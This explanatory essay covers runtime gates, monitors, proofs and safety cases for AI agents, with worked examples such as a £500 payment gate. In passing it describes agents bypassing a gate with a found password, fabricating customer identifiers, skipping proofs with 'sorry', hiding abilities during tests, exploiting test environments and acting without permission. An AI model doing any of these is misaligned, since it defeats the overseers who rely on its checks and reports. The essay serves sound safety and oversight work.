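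## Can an unproved component be kept safe by a proved one around it?

Nobody can prove that a language model will propose only sensible payments. But if every payment has to pass through a short conventional program, engineers can prove properties of that program without proving anything about the model. Such a program, called a *runtime gate*, checks each proposed action against fixed rules and blocks any that break them.

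### A spending limit proved by induction

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and must not spend more than £500 in total. The gate stores a number, *spent*, which starts at 0. When the agent proposes a payment of x pounds, the gate checks that x is positive and that *spent* + x is at most 500. If both are true, it makes the payment and adds x to *spent*. Otherwise it does nothing.

If the agent proposes payments of £200, £250, £100 and £50 in turn, the gate pays the first two. It refuses the third, which would bring the total to £550, and pays the fourth, which brings the total to exactly £500. It then refuses any further payment.

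The proof uses an invariant, as Dijkstra's did for the remainder program. Here the invariant is that spent is at most 500.

1. At the start, spent is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose it holds after some number of proposals, and the agent makes another. If the gate pays, it has just checked that the new total is at most 500. If the gate refuses, spent keeps its old value, which was already at most 500.

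The limit therefore holds after any number of proposals. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses x, so it still applies if the agent misreads an invoice, if an attacker controls the agent, or if the agent tries a million amounts in search of one that breaks the limit.

Without the condition that x is positive, the agent could propose −£300 and lower spent from 500 to 200. If the bank ignored the negative payment, the agent could then pay out another £300. In total, £800 would have left the account, even though the proof that spent never exceeds 500 would still be valid. The arithmetic also has to be exact. With 32-bit integers, 400 + 2,147,483,647 comes out negative and passes the check. Comparing x with 500 − spent avoids the overflow, because that difference always lies between 0 and 500.

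### What the payment proof leaves open

The gate checks only the amount, so it will allow a £500 payment to a fraudster. Engineers can add a list of approved payees and prove that money goes to nobody else. Someone then has to keep the list correct, and a forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank details could corrupt it.

The gate also can't determine whether the company owes the money. That depends on whether the goods arrived and whether someone has already paid for them another way. A rule could require a matching delivery record, but the proof would then depend on the record being true.

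Even the £500 limit depends on an accurate ledger, because the proof covers the stored value of `spent`, not the money that has left the company's bank account. If the gate pays first and crashes before recording the payment, `spent` is too low when it restarts, and the agent can overspend. If the gate records the payment first and crashes before paying, `spent` is too high, so part of the budget can't be used, but the limit still holds.

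Running two copies of the gate causes another problem. Suppose both read that £300 has been spent, and each then receives a proposal for £200. Each calculates a total of £500 and pays, so the company has spent £700. Ten copies that all start from zero could spend £5,000. To prevent this, each copy must read, check and update the total in a single step that no other copy can interrupt, which databases can provide. Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs they reported in places like this, where proved code interacts with the disk and the network.

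Finally, the agent must have no way to pay except through the gate. If it finds the bank password in a file, it can make payments that the gate doesn't check.

### When refusing is not safe

The induction works partly because refusing a payment changes nothing, but a car keeps moving if a gate rejects its next command. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, handles such systems by keeping a second controller in reserve. A complex controller normally runs the system. A simple one, whose behaviour engineers can prove, takes over before the system reaches a state from which the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

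A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. The simple controller only brakes, at 6 m/s², and needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. The switch chooses between the controllers ten times a second, and between choices the complex controller might accelerate by up to 3 m/s². In a tenth of a second the car would then cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, and it would need another 34.3 metres to stop. So the switch leaves the complex controller in charge only if the obstacle is at least 36.4 metres away.

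The invariant here is that the car still has room to stop by braking. If the check passes, the invariant will hold a tenth of a second later, whatever the complex controller does. If it fails, the simple controller brakes, which preserves the invariant because a car that has room to stop still has room as it brakes.

The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 6 m/s². On a wet road where they deliver only 4 m/s², a car that starts braking at 36.4 metres hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second. Designers can assume weaker brakes, but the simple controller will intervene earlier and more often. The switch also needs the obstacle's position, which usually comes from a perception system that nobody has proved correct.

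*Shielding* applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers model how each action changes the relevant part of the world. They list all states that are not themselves unsafe, then repeatedly delete every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list. Every state left on the list has a safe action, and the shield blocks any action that could lead to a state off the list.

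Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per step and must never run out away from its charger. The first pass deletes states in which it has one unit left and is two or more steps away. The next deletes those in which it has two units left and is three or more steps away, and so on. The surviving states are those with at least as many units as steps to the charger. If the robot is five steps away with six units left, the shield stops it from moving farther away. A gate that only checked whether the next step would empty the battery would allow the move, and the robot would be stranded later.

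The learning program can then explore freely among the permitted actions, as long as the model is right. The model is hard to build because even thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states, and for many environments nobody knows exactly what each action can lead to.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates such a model from recorded runs. It reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often one combination follows another. In one illustration, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and on 31 of those occasions it turned the stove on next, so the model gives this step a probability of 16.85%. During a run, the monitor calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its present state, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

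In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider at that point cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but reduced task completion further. In driving scenarios, the monitor used a threshold that produced no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance. These results are useful but are not guarantees, because the model comes from past runs and a distribution shift can make its probabilities wrong.

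### Rules for an agent's tool calls

For agents that work on computers, security engineers call this kind of gate a *reference monitor*. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The monitor intercepts a tool call and computes the state the call would lead to. If the policy allows that state, the monitor runs the call and records the new state. Otherwise it blocks the call and sends the agent the reason. The payment gate is a small example whose state is a single number.

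Real policies can contain dozens of rules in ordinary prose. Earlier researchers wrote a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records, but hand-coded only 23 of them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate the policy into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. A conventional program checked the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect. Other language models then judged whether the rules matched the prose.

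Mondl and colleagues, who work at the company Sondera, replayed recorded runs through the finished rules. The rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, on ordinary tasks as well as on those designed to provoke violations. A gate that refused every change would block 100%, so this result doesn't show that the rules are good. Two of the rules that applied most often required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with and to get confirmation before changing a record. Because the runs were recorded, the agent couldn't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the rules.

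Cedar also evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. To enforce a £500 limit, another component would have to store the amount spent and supply it with each request. That component would have the same problems with crashes and simultaneous payments as the ledger above.

### What blocking costs

A gate that refuses every payment keeps to the spending limit but pays no bills. To judge a gate, an operator therefore needs to know how many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The survey attributes this to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block.

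The original experiment supports a narrower conclusion. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open-weight models with τ-bench's simulated airline and retail customers. In one version, the agent acted directly. In another, the same model, under separate instructions, also checked each proposed action against the company's policy and could reject it. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed, and how many of those they completed without breaking a rule.

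| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents almost never completed a task safely even when nothing blocked them, so blocking can't have caused the low figures. Dantas and colleagues list "Enforcement reduces SSR" among the field's main claims, where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely. In this experiment, that share stayed the same or rose slightly with enforcement.

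Most violations involved details the agent had made up. In one retail task, a customer was unwilling to give identifying information. The agent, which had no verifier, looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop's system gave it access to an account. GPT-OSS-20B made up or misused identifiers in 93.7% of its retail runs.

The 94% figure comes from the same model and domain, but it counts individual proposals, and a single violation makes a whole run unsafe. If a run contains ten forbidden proposals and the verifier has an independent 94% chance of catching each, it catches all ten only 54% of the time. That alone can't explain a safe completion rate of 0.6%. Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty determining whether an identifier came from a real source. The 94% may therefore mainly reflect the kinds of violation the verifier could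 recognise.

Being blocked only modestly reduced the agents' chances of completing a task. They completed 18.7% of tasks in which the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of tasks with neither a rejection nor a tool error. The larger drawback was the extra computing, as agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text with planning and verification added.

This verifier was a language model with instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about proved gates. Sah and colleagues suggest adding a conventional check that every identifier in a tool call has already appeared in the results of earlier calls. A version that also accepted details from the customer's own messages would have stopped "John Doe". Engineers could prove that no made-up identifier gets through, although a customer could still give someone else's name.

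Another way to reduce this drawback is to steer the agent towards a permitted action. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that checks a tool call while the model is generating it and excludes continuations that would break a rule, so the model has to produce a call that complies. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

All these numbers are provisional. Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims on GRADE, a scale medical researchers use to rate how certain a finding is. Seven claims, including those about blocking, early warnings and full compliance, received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of these seven rests on only one or two studies. The other two claims received "moderate". The survey also has weaknesses, since a single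 reviewer chose the studies and a later check found ten relevant ones that the original search had missed.

### Outputs that carry their own proof

An operator can also require the component to justify its output with a proof. The component might submit a program with a proof in Dafny, or a mathematical result with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A conventional checker accepts or rejects the proof, so it doesn't matter how the component found it.

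Proof checking has an advantage over testing. A faulty program can pass tests after enough attempts, but repeated attempts won't get an invalid proof accepted unless they uncover a bug in the checker. The checker must also reject shortcuts. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Dafny lets an author assume a fact without proving it. Both are useful for unfinished work, but an agent could use them to skip the hard part.

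Dantas and colleagues report that DafnyPro, which uses a language model to write proofs about programs, solved 86% of the problems in the DafnyBench benchmark. That was 16 percentage points better than the previous best, though this claim is also rated "very low". A failed attempt leaves the operator without a proof but gives no false assurance. The benchmark supplies both the program and its specification, so the 86% does not cover the work of deciding what to prove.

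A proof of the wrong statement can look just as convincing as a proof of the right one. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items of the input.

A mistake in the statement being proved can be hard to see. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. If a programmer stores an account balance as a natural number, the statement that the balance never falls below zero is true whatever the payment program does. The checker will accept a one-line proof of it, even if the program can pay out more than the account holds.

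*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested how accurately language models translate descriptions of simple planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. A conventional planner can then find a sequence of actions that is certain to reach the goal stated in the PDDL. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the problem in the text. A planner would therefore have solved the wrong problem for about three-quarters of the solvable translations.

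Zuo and colleagues detected this by turning each translation and a known correct version into graphs of objects and their relations, then testing whether the graphs matched. An operator with a new task has no correct version to compare with. Dantas and colleagues report that the best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%. Both figures come from three simple kinds of task. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so newer models may do much better. For temporal logic, which expresses rules such as "check identity before changing a booking", the survey reports 44.4% to 86.1%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

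A person can still act as the oracle for the specification by comparing the formal statement with what they meant. For many programs, the statement is much shorter than the proof.

### Rules that depend on a judgement

"Never send an outsider a file that contains personal data" is a sensible rule, but a gate can't use arithmetic to determine whether a file contains personal data. It has to rely on a classifier, which usually returns a probability.

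The simplest approach is to treat every probability below some threshold as a "no". Suppose a tool call draws on two messages, and the classifier gives a 45% chance that the first contains company secrets and a 25% chance for the second. With a threshold of 50%, the gate treats both as free of secrets and allows the call. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is 59% if the two are independent, and can be as high as 70% if they are not.

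Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and calculate the highest overall risk consistent with them. In their example, an agent removes personal data from file A with a redaction tool, joins the result to file B, and sends the combined file to a supplier. File A has a 90% chance of containing personal data, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool has a 10% chance of failing. The combined file contains personal data if B does, or if A does and the tool fails.

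If all three facts are independent, the chance that A contains personal data and the tool fails is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The overall risk is then

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%

But the tool might fail only when file A contains personal data, perhaps because it never recognises a certain kind of address. The first risk is then 10%. If these failures also never coincide with personal data in file B, the two risks add up to 30%, the highest possible total. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, the gate should block this file, although a calculation that assumes independence would let it through.

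With more facts, a computer has to search for the worst combination. Each fact is true or false, so n facts give 2ⁿ possible situations. The exact method chooses a probability for each situation so that the unsafe ones have the highest possible total probability while each fact keeps its known probability. With thirty facts, it has to find about a billion probabilities.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. Every possible combination of probabilities satisfies these looser conditions, but some impossible ones do too, so the highest risk under them is at least as high as the true worst case. A gate that uses this upper bound may block some harmless actions, but it never allows one whose worst-case risk is above the limit. If the engineers know that certain failures are independent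 or tend to occur together, they can add that as a condition, which often lowers the bound.

The researchers tested the method on 197 recorded sequences of computer commands and 377 other agent runs, with three risk limits. It blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct by that standard. On the command sequences, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the actions that exceeded the limit. The new calculation averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. However, the researchers generated the classifier's probabilities at random and judged each decision against the exact worst case. The experiment therefore shows that the approximation is good, but not how many real leaks the method would prevent.

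The bound is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose testing the redaction tool on files with known contents and calculating an upper limit on its failure rate. If the tool makes no mistakes in 3,000 files, that limit is about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule. The proof therefore depends partly on a test, and the test files have to resemble those the agent will handle.

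The method also assumes that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. If someone words a document so that the classifier overlooks a secret, the calculated bound may be far too low.

Over long runs, the bound can become too cautious to be useful. If an agent combines ten files, each with a 5% chance of containing personal data, the worst-case risk is 50%. With twenty files it is 100%, so the gate blocks the action whatever the limit. But the actual risk would be 64% if the files were independent and 5% if they all contained the same data.

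The gate also needs a rule describing what each command does with the data. Engineers can write one for copying a file, since the copy contains whatever the original did. They can't write one in advance for a script that the agent writes during the task.

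## Should systems that cannot be proved correct be deployed on test evidence?

A gate can guarantee that an agent never spends more than £500, but nobody can prove that the agent will pay the right bills, so someone has to decide whether to use the agent without that proof. Researchers who worry about AI systems that could kill thousands of people tend to ask for proof. Others doubt that a proof can cover those dangers. Car and aircraft regulators have long accepted machines that sometimes fail, provided they fail rarely enough.

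### The case for demanding proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take the strictest view in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. A very capable system may get around a safeguard in a way that no tester imagined, but it cannot do what a valid proof rules out, however intelligent it is. They would let AI systems write programs together with their proofs, and trust only the proof checker. They hope that AI tools will extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as conventional code, which is easier to verify.

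Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the task into three parts. For an AI controller that decides when thousands of home batteries charge and discharge, the *world model* describes mathematically how each decision changes the voltage in the local cables, including the uncertainty about demand and sunshine. The *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable, for example that every house gets between 216 and 253 volts. The *verifier* checks a proof that the controller meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee can be a probability, such as less than one chance in a million per year that any house's voltage leaves the permitted range. In Jackson's terms, the world model supplies the environment assumptions.

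Defenders of this approach accept that test statistics bound the failure rate when real use resembles the tests, and that most software companies can repair bugs as they turn up. But attackers look for the exceptions, such as an overlong input that lets them read memory they shouldn't. Such attacks used to need rare skills, but after the events at Hugging Face in July 2026, it is hard to argue that they still do.

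### What ARIA's programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. In August 2024, the German magazine t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* described the plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical proofs to check other AI agents in areas such as transport and energy. At the time, gatekeepers were purely hypothetical, and formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

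ARIA has since changed much of the plan. In November 2025 it dropped the part that would have trained specialised AI systems for the work. Dalrymple wrote in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that a timely international agreement to use such gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million into mathematical tools and cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, eight new projects sharing £22 million will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure.

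The first round of applications had nine teams. One at Oxford set out to write safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) attributes the power industry's failure to adopt such methods to the lack of safety guarantees. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now developing tools with companies. The programme ends in 2027, and ARIA has not reported any power grid or supply chain that already runs under a proved guarantee.

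ARIA's change of plan is only weak evidence against guaranteed-safe AI, because the reason ARIA gave was the speed of AI progress, not any failure of the proofs. But ARIA cut back the part of the programme that would have tested the boldest claim, that people can prove useful things about an AI system's effects on the physical world.

Proofs about software have advanced further. In November 2026, UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* relayed an Ars Technica report on a four-week project in which AI agents helped to prove several security guarantees of the messaging service Signal. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be proved secure. This is good evidence that the specification was strict enough to exclude real faults. The proof covers parts of the protocol, not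 the whole app. People reviewed the key stages, and the Signal Foundation's earlier formal work sped up the project.

### Errors in the proof and errors about the world

Littlewood and Strigini, who showed how little a long run without failure proves, also raised two objections to proofs. The first is that a proof may contain mistakes, whether a person or a program produced it. An assessor could in principle estimate the probability that a proof is wrong, say 1 in 10,000. But if it is wrong, the assessor has no idea how often the product fails, which could be hardly ever or every time. So the proof alone cannot support a claim that the chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly, and programs that check every step of a proof have achieved much of that reduction.

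Better proof techniques don't remove Littlewood and Strigini's second objection, that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real ones. Bridge builders face the same problem and add a safety margin. A bridge that can carry twice the expected load will survive many errors in the engineers' model. Software has no general equivalent, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of none that did. Years of random testing found no bug in the proved core of the compiler CompCert, which suggests that some such proofs now exist.

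Critics of guaranteed-safe AI apply this objection to the dangers that its supporters fear most. To prove that a new drug from an AI system will harm no patient, engineers would need a mathematical model of the human body and measurements of each patient precise enough to use it. To prove that a chatbot will never talk anyone into violence, they would need a model of the people it talks to. Even chip designers, who work with ones and zeros and try to make their designs easy to check, can formally verify only parts of a large chip. AI might eventually build the missing models, but a system able to do that could itself be one that people wanted to control.

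Supporters can reply by choosing a property that needs a smaller model. For example, they could prove that a machine for making DNA accepts only orders that an approved laboratory has signed. That takes a model of the machine and the signature scheme, but not of any biology. The proved property still falls short of the real aim, since an approved laboratory may order something dangerous. Ammann accepts that as proofs multiply, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme is building tools to help people examine them. She also notes that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them.

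This reply is convincing for machines that do one narrow task, but much weaker for a general assistant, because the assistant's dangerous actions don't all pass through a single point.

Tests run the real product, with its real brakes and compiler, so they can reveal mistakes in the description that every proof relies on.

### The standard for people and ordinary machines

Surgeons are allowed to operate without proof that they will never make a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgery is quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly by operating where human surgeons can't. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own models. It considers a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible" and would ideally aim to bound the probability of catastrophe.

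Even aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours allows for accidents. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a system that just meets this target has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 such systems, the fleet would have about ten failures on average over that time.

A demand for absolute correctness would rule out most machines and every profession. But passing the same test doesn't justify the same trust in an AI component as in a person. A British driving test takes about 40 minutes, which by the 3/n rule provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. It works because the examiner can rely on what is already known about the tens of millions of people who have passed similar tests, and the candidate has eyes, reflexes and a wish to stay alive much like theirs. There is no comparable population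 from which to predict how a new AI system will behave.

The comparison with people is also a weaker justification when the harm can't be undone. It makes sense to test, deploy carefully and repair if operators can undo a mistake and learn from it, but otherwise the first failure does its full damage. Chip makers learned this in 1994, when Intel's Pentium processor was found to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions because five entries were missing from a table. Intel estimated that the fault affected one in nine billion random divisions, far too few for ordinary testing to find. The fault was in the hardware, so customers couldn't download a repair, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Intel later used formal proofs on its arithmetic circuits.

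OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its criteria for the risks it tracks most closely include severe harm that would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Models with "High" capability in such an area need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

A large number of uses does not by itself mean more mistakes than before. If an AI system takes over a million decisions from people and makes mistakes at the same rate they did, the total number of mistakes stays the same. The total rises if the system is so cheap that people use it far more often. If a single failure would be a disaster, the number of uses matters a great deal, because a one-in-a-million chance of failure per use adds up to a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million uses.

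People also fail separately, whereas copies of a program can fail together. Suppose 10,000 doctors each see one patient with a rare disease, and each independently has a 1% chance of missing it. About 100 patients will go undiagnosed, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose all the doctors rely on one AI system, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it miss the disease every time. The expected number is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that no patients are missed and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. A second doctor would catch many of the first doctor's mistakes, but a second copy of the system would have the same flaw. Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair reaches every copy. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars within two weeks, which is faster than a lesson spreads among 3,000 human drivers.

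The comparison with people is a good argument for deploying an AI system on test evidence when the system takes over a familiar task in which each mistake harms few people and someone can notice and correct it. The argument is poor when one flaw could do irreversible harm everywhere at once, because no surgeon or driver poses that kind of risk.

### How a safety case combines the evidence

Engineers in safety-critical industries often combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie the safety claim to a given context, so a safety case for a car in Phoenix does not cover the same car in Oslo.

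Consider the agent that pays a company's bills, with a gate that now limits it to £500 a day. The top claim is that no fault in the agent will cost the company more than £1,500. The invented evidence below supports it:

- A proof shows that the agent can't spend more than £500 in a day.
- The company limits the agent's use to domestic suppliers on an approved list.
- An accountant compares payments with bills and can switch the agent off. In a trial with 600 deliberately wrong payments, the accountant caught every one within three days.

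At £500 a day, three days come to £1,500. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1 in 200 wrong payments goes unnoticed by the accountant for more than three days. The argument's main strength is that it does not depend on an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that advanced AI is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The argument about the accountant belongs with control measures. Tests are the natural evidence for inability, but a system that hides its abilities could pass them.

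Proofs and tests can strengthen each other considerably. Let e be the chance that a proof is flawed. If the proof is sound, the software never fails, and if it is flawed, the software fails with some unknown probability q on each case. After n independent passes, the expected failure probability is roughly

e · q(1 − q)ⁿ

because a faulty program would have had to survive all n tests. A large q would very probably have shown up in testing, and a small q does little damage, so the expression can never exceed about e/(2.7n). With e at 1 in 10,000 and 3,000 passes, it is at most about 1 in 80 million. Neither the proof nor the tests could support a figure like that alone.

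### Where the combination misleads

That calculation treats the proof and the tests as independent evidence, but they may share an assumption. Suppose the software controls a car's brakes, and both the proof and the tests assume a dry road. If there is a 1% chance that this assumption is false in real use, and the brakes then fail once in 1,000 cases, the extra risk is 1 in 100,000, about 800 times the figure the engineers calculated. The value of e is also hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people who argue for very strict targets usually combine their evidence in an informal and often unconvincing way.

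Recent plans to examine OpenAI's models contain a similar dependence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will assess:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
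2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

If the fourth supporting claim is false, the evidence for the second and third loses much of its value, because a clean record may mean only that nobody noticed the failures. Apollo's team of six has four months for the work and will publish its limitations. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

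A safety case also covers only the hazards that someone listed. Uber's designers had not considered people who cross outside a crosswalk, so a well-argued case about the hazards they did consider would not have made Elaine Herzberg any safer.

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006, an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had missed the fire hazard that a careful analysis should have found.

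### What regulators and developers ask for now

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note. For software, authorities rely on DO-178C, a standard that requires evidence of how developers worked and what they checked. Its requirements are stricter where a failure would be worse. At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. A supplement allows formal proofs to replace some tests. Developers must also trace their code back to requirements, which they can't do for the individual numbers in a trained network. Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when everything else on the aircraft has to meet them. The exemption has worked tolerably well, but that record comes from conventional programs.

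American car makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mostly after problems appear, as it did with Waymo. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than requiring them to match the average driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless driving.

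Frontier AI developers are still deciding what standards to set for themselves. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for frontier training can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected behaviour emerges at each new level of capability.

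The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the safeguards in the guidelines. Developers should:

- review training data and penalise models that exploit their test environments;
- track how often models recognise a test, and block progress above a set threshold;
- attack their own sandboxes with models from the current training run;
- keep records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them;
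- monitor runs live and pause them automatically when something serious happens.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover when a model is safe enough to release or use internally.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. These measures combine test evidence with a barrier and monitoring for whatever gets through it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount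 to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they rely on lists of known risks, and he would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if something prevented it.

Governments ask mainly for openness and risk management. OpenAI (2026) says its governance framework addresses California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Developers still have no common measure of good evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to supply shared definitions of it. On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would depend on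 whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This proposal is much weaker than Tegmark and Omohundro's, but it would also require developers to show safety first.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes are about facts that nobody knows yet. Supporters and critics of guaranteed-safe AI disagree about how large a system AI-assisted proofs will cover in a few years, and projects like the one on Signal will show who was right. They also disagree about whether anyone can write a useful world model for medicine or persuasion. An experiment could measure how many attempts at misbehaviour a monitor catches.

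Outsiders have little evidence of how often models misbehave. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes reports from September 2026 on models that hid mistakes, invented data or acted without permission. OpenAI said the six cases did not indicate how often models behave this way.

Better measurements won't settle how much risk is acceptable or who may impose it. In the exchange that Mowshowitz recounts, Sean Heelan objected that OpenAI assumes training must go on and then tries to minimise incidents. In his view, a company may train such models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with anyone else's systems, and any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did, but he wouldn't accept unlimited damage. The two could agree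 on every probability and still disagree about which risks are acceptable. Heelan's position protects outsiders who never agreed to the risk, while Mowshowitz's allows useful work that can't meet a perfect standard.

The hardest disputes mix both kinds of question. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of a disaster is between zero and 1%. One person refuses to deploy the system until its developer can rule out the upper part of that range, while another wants evidence of danger before giving up the benefits. More testing can narrow the range, but not enough for very rare disasters, so someone has to decide which side bears the burden of proof.
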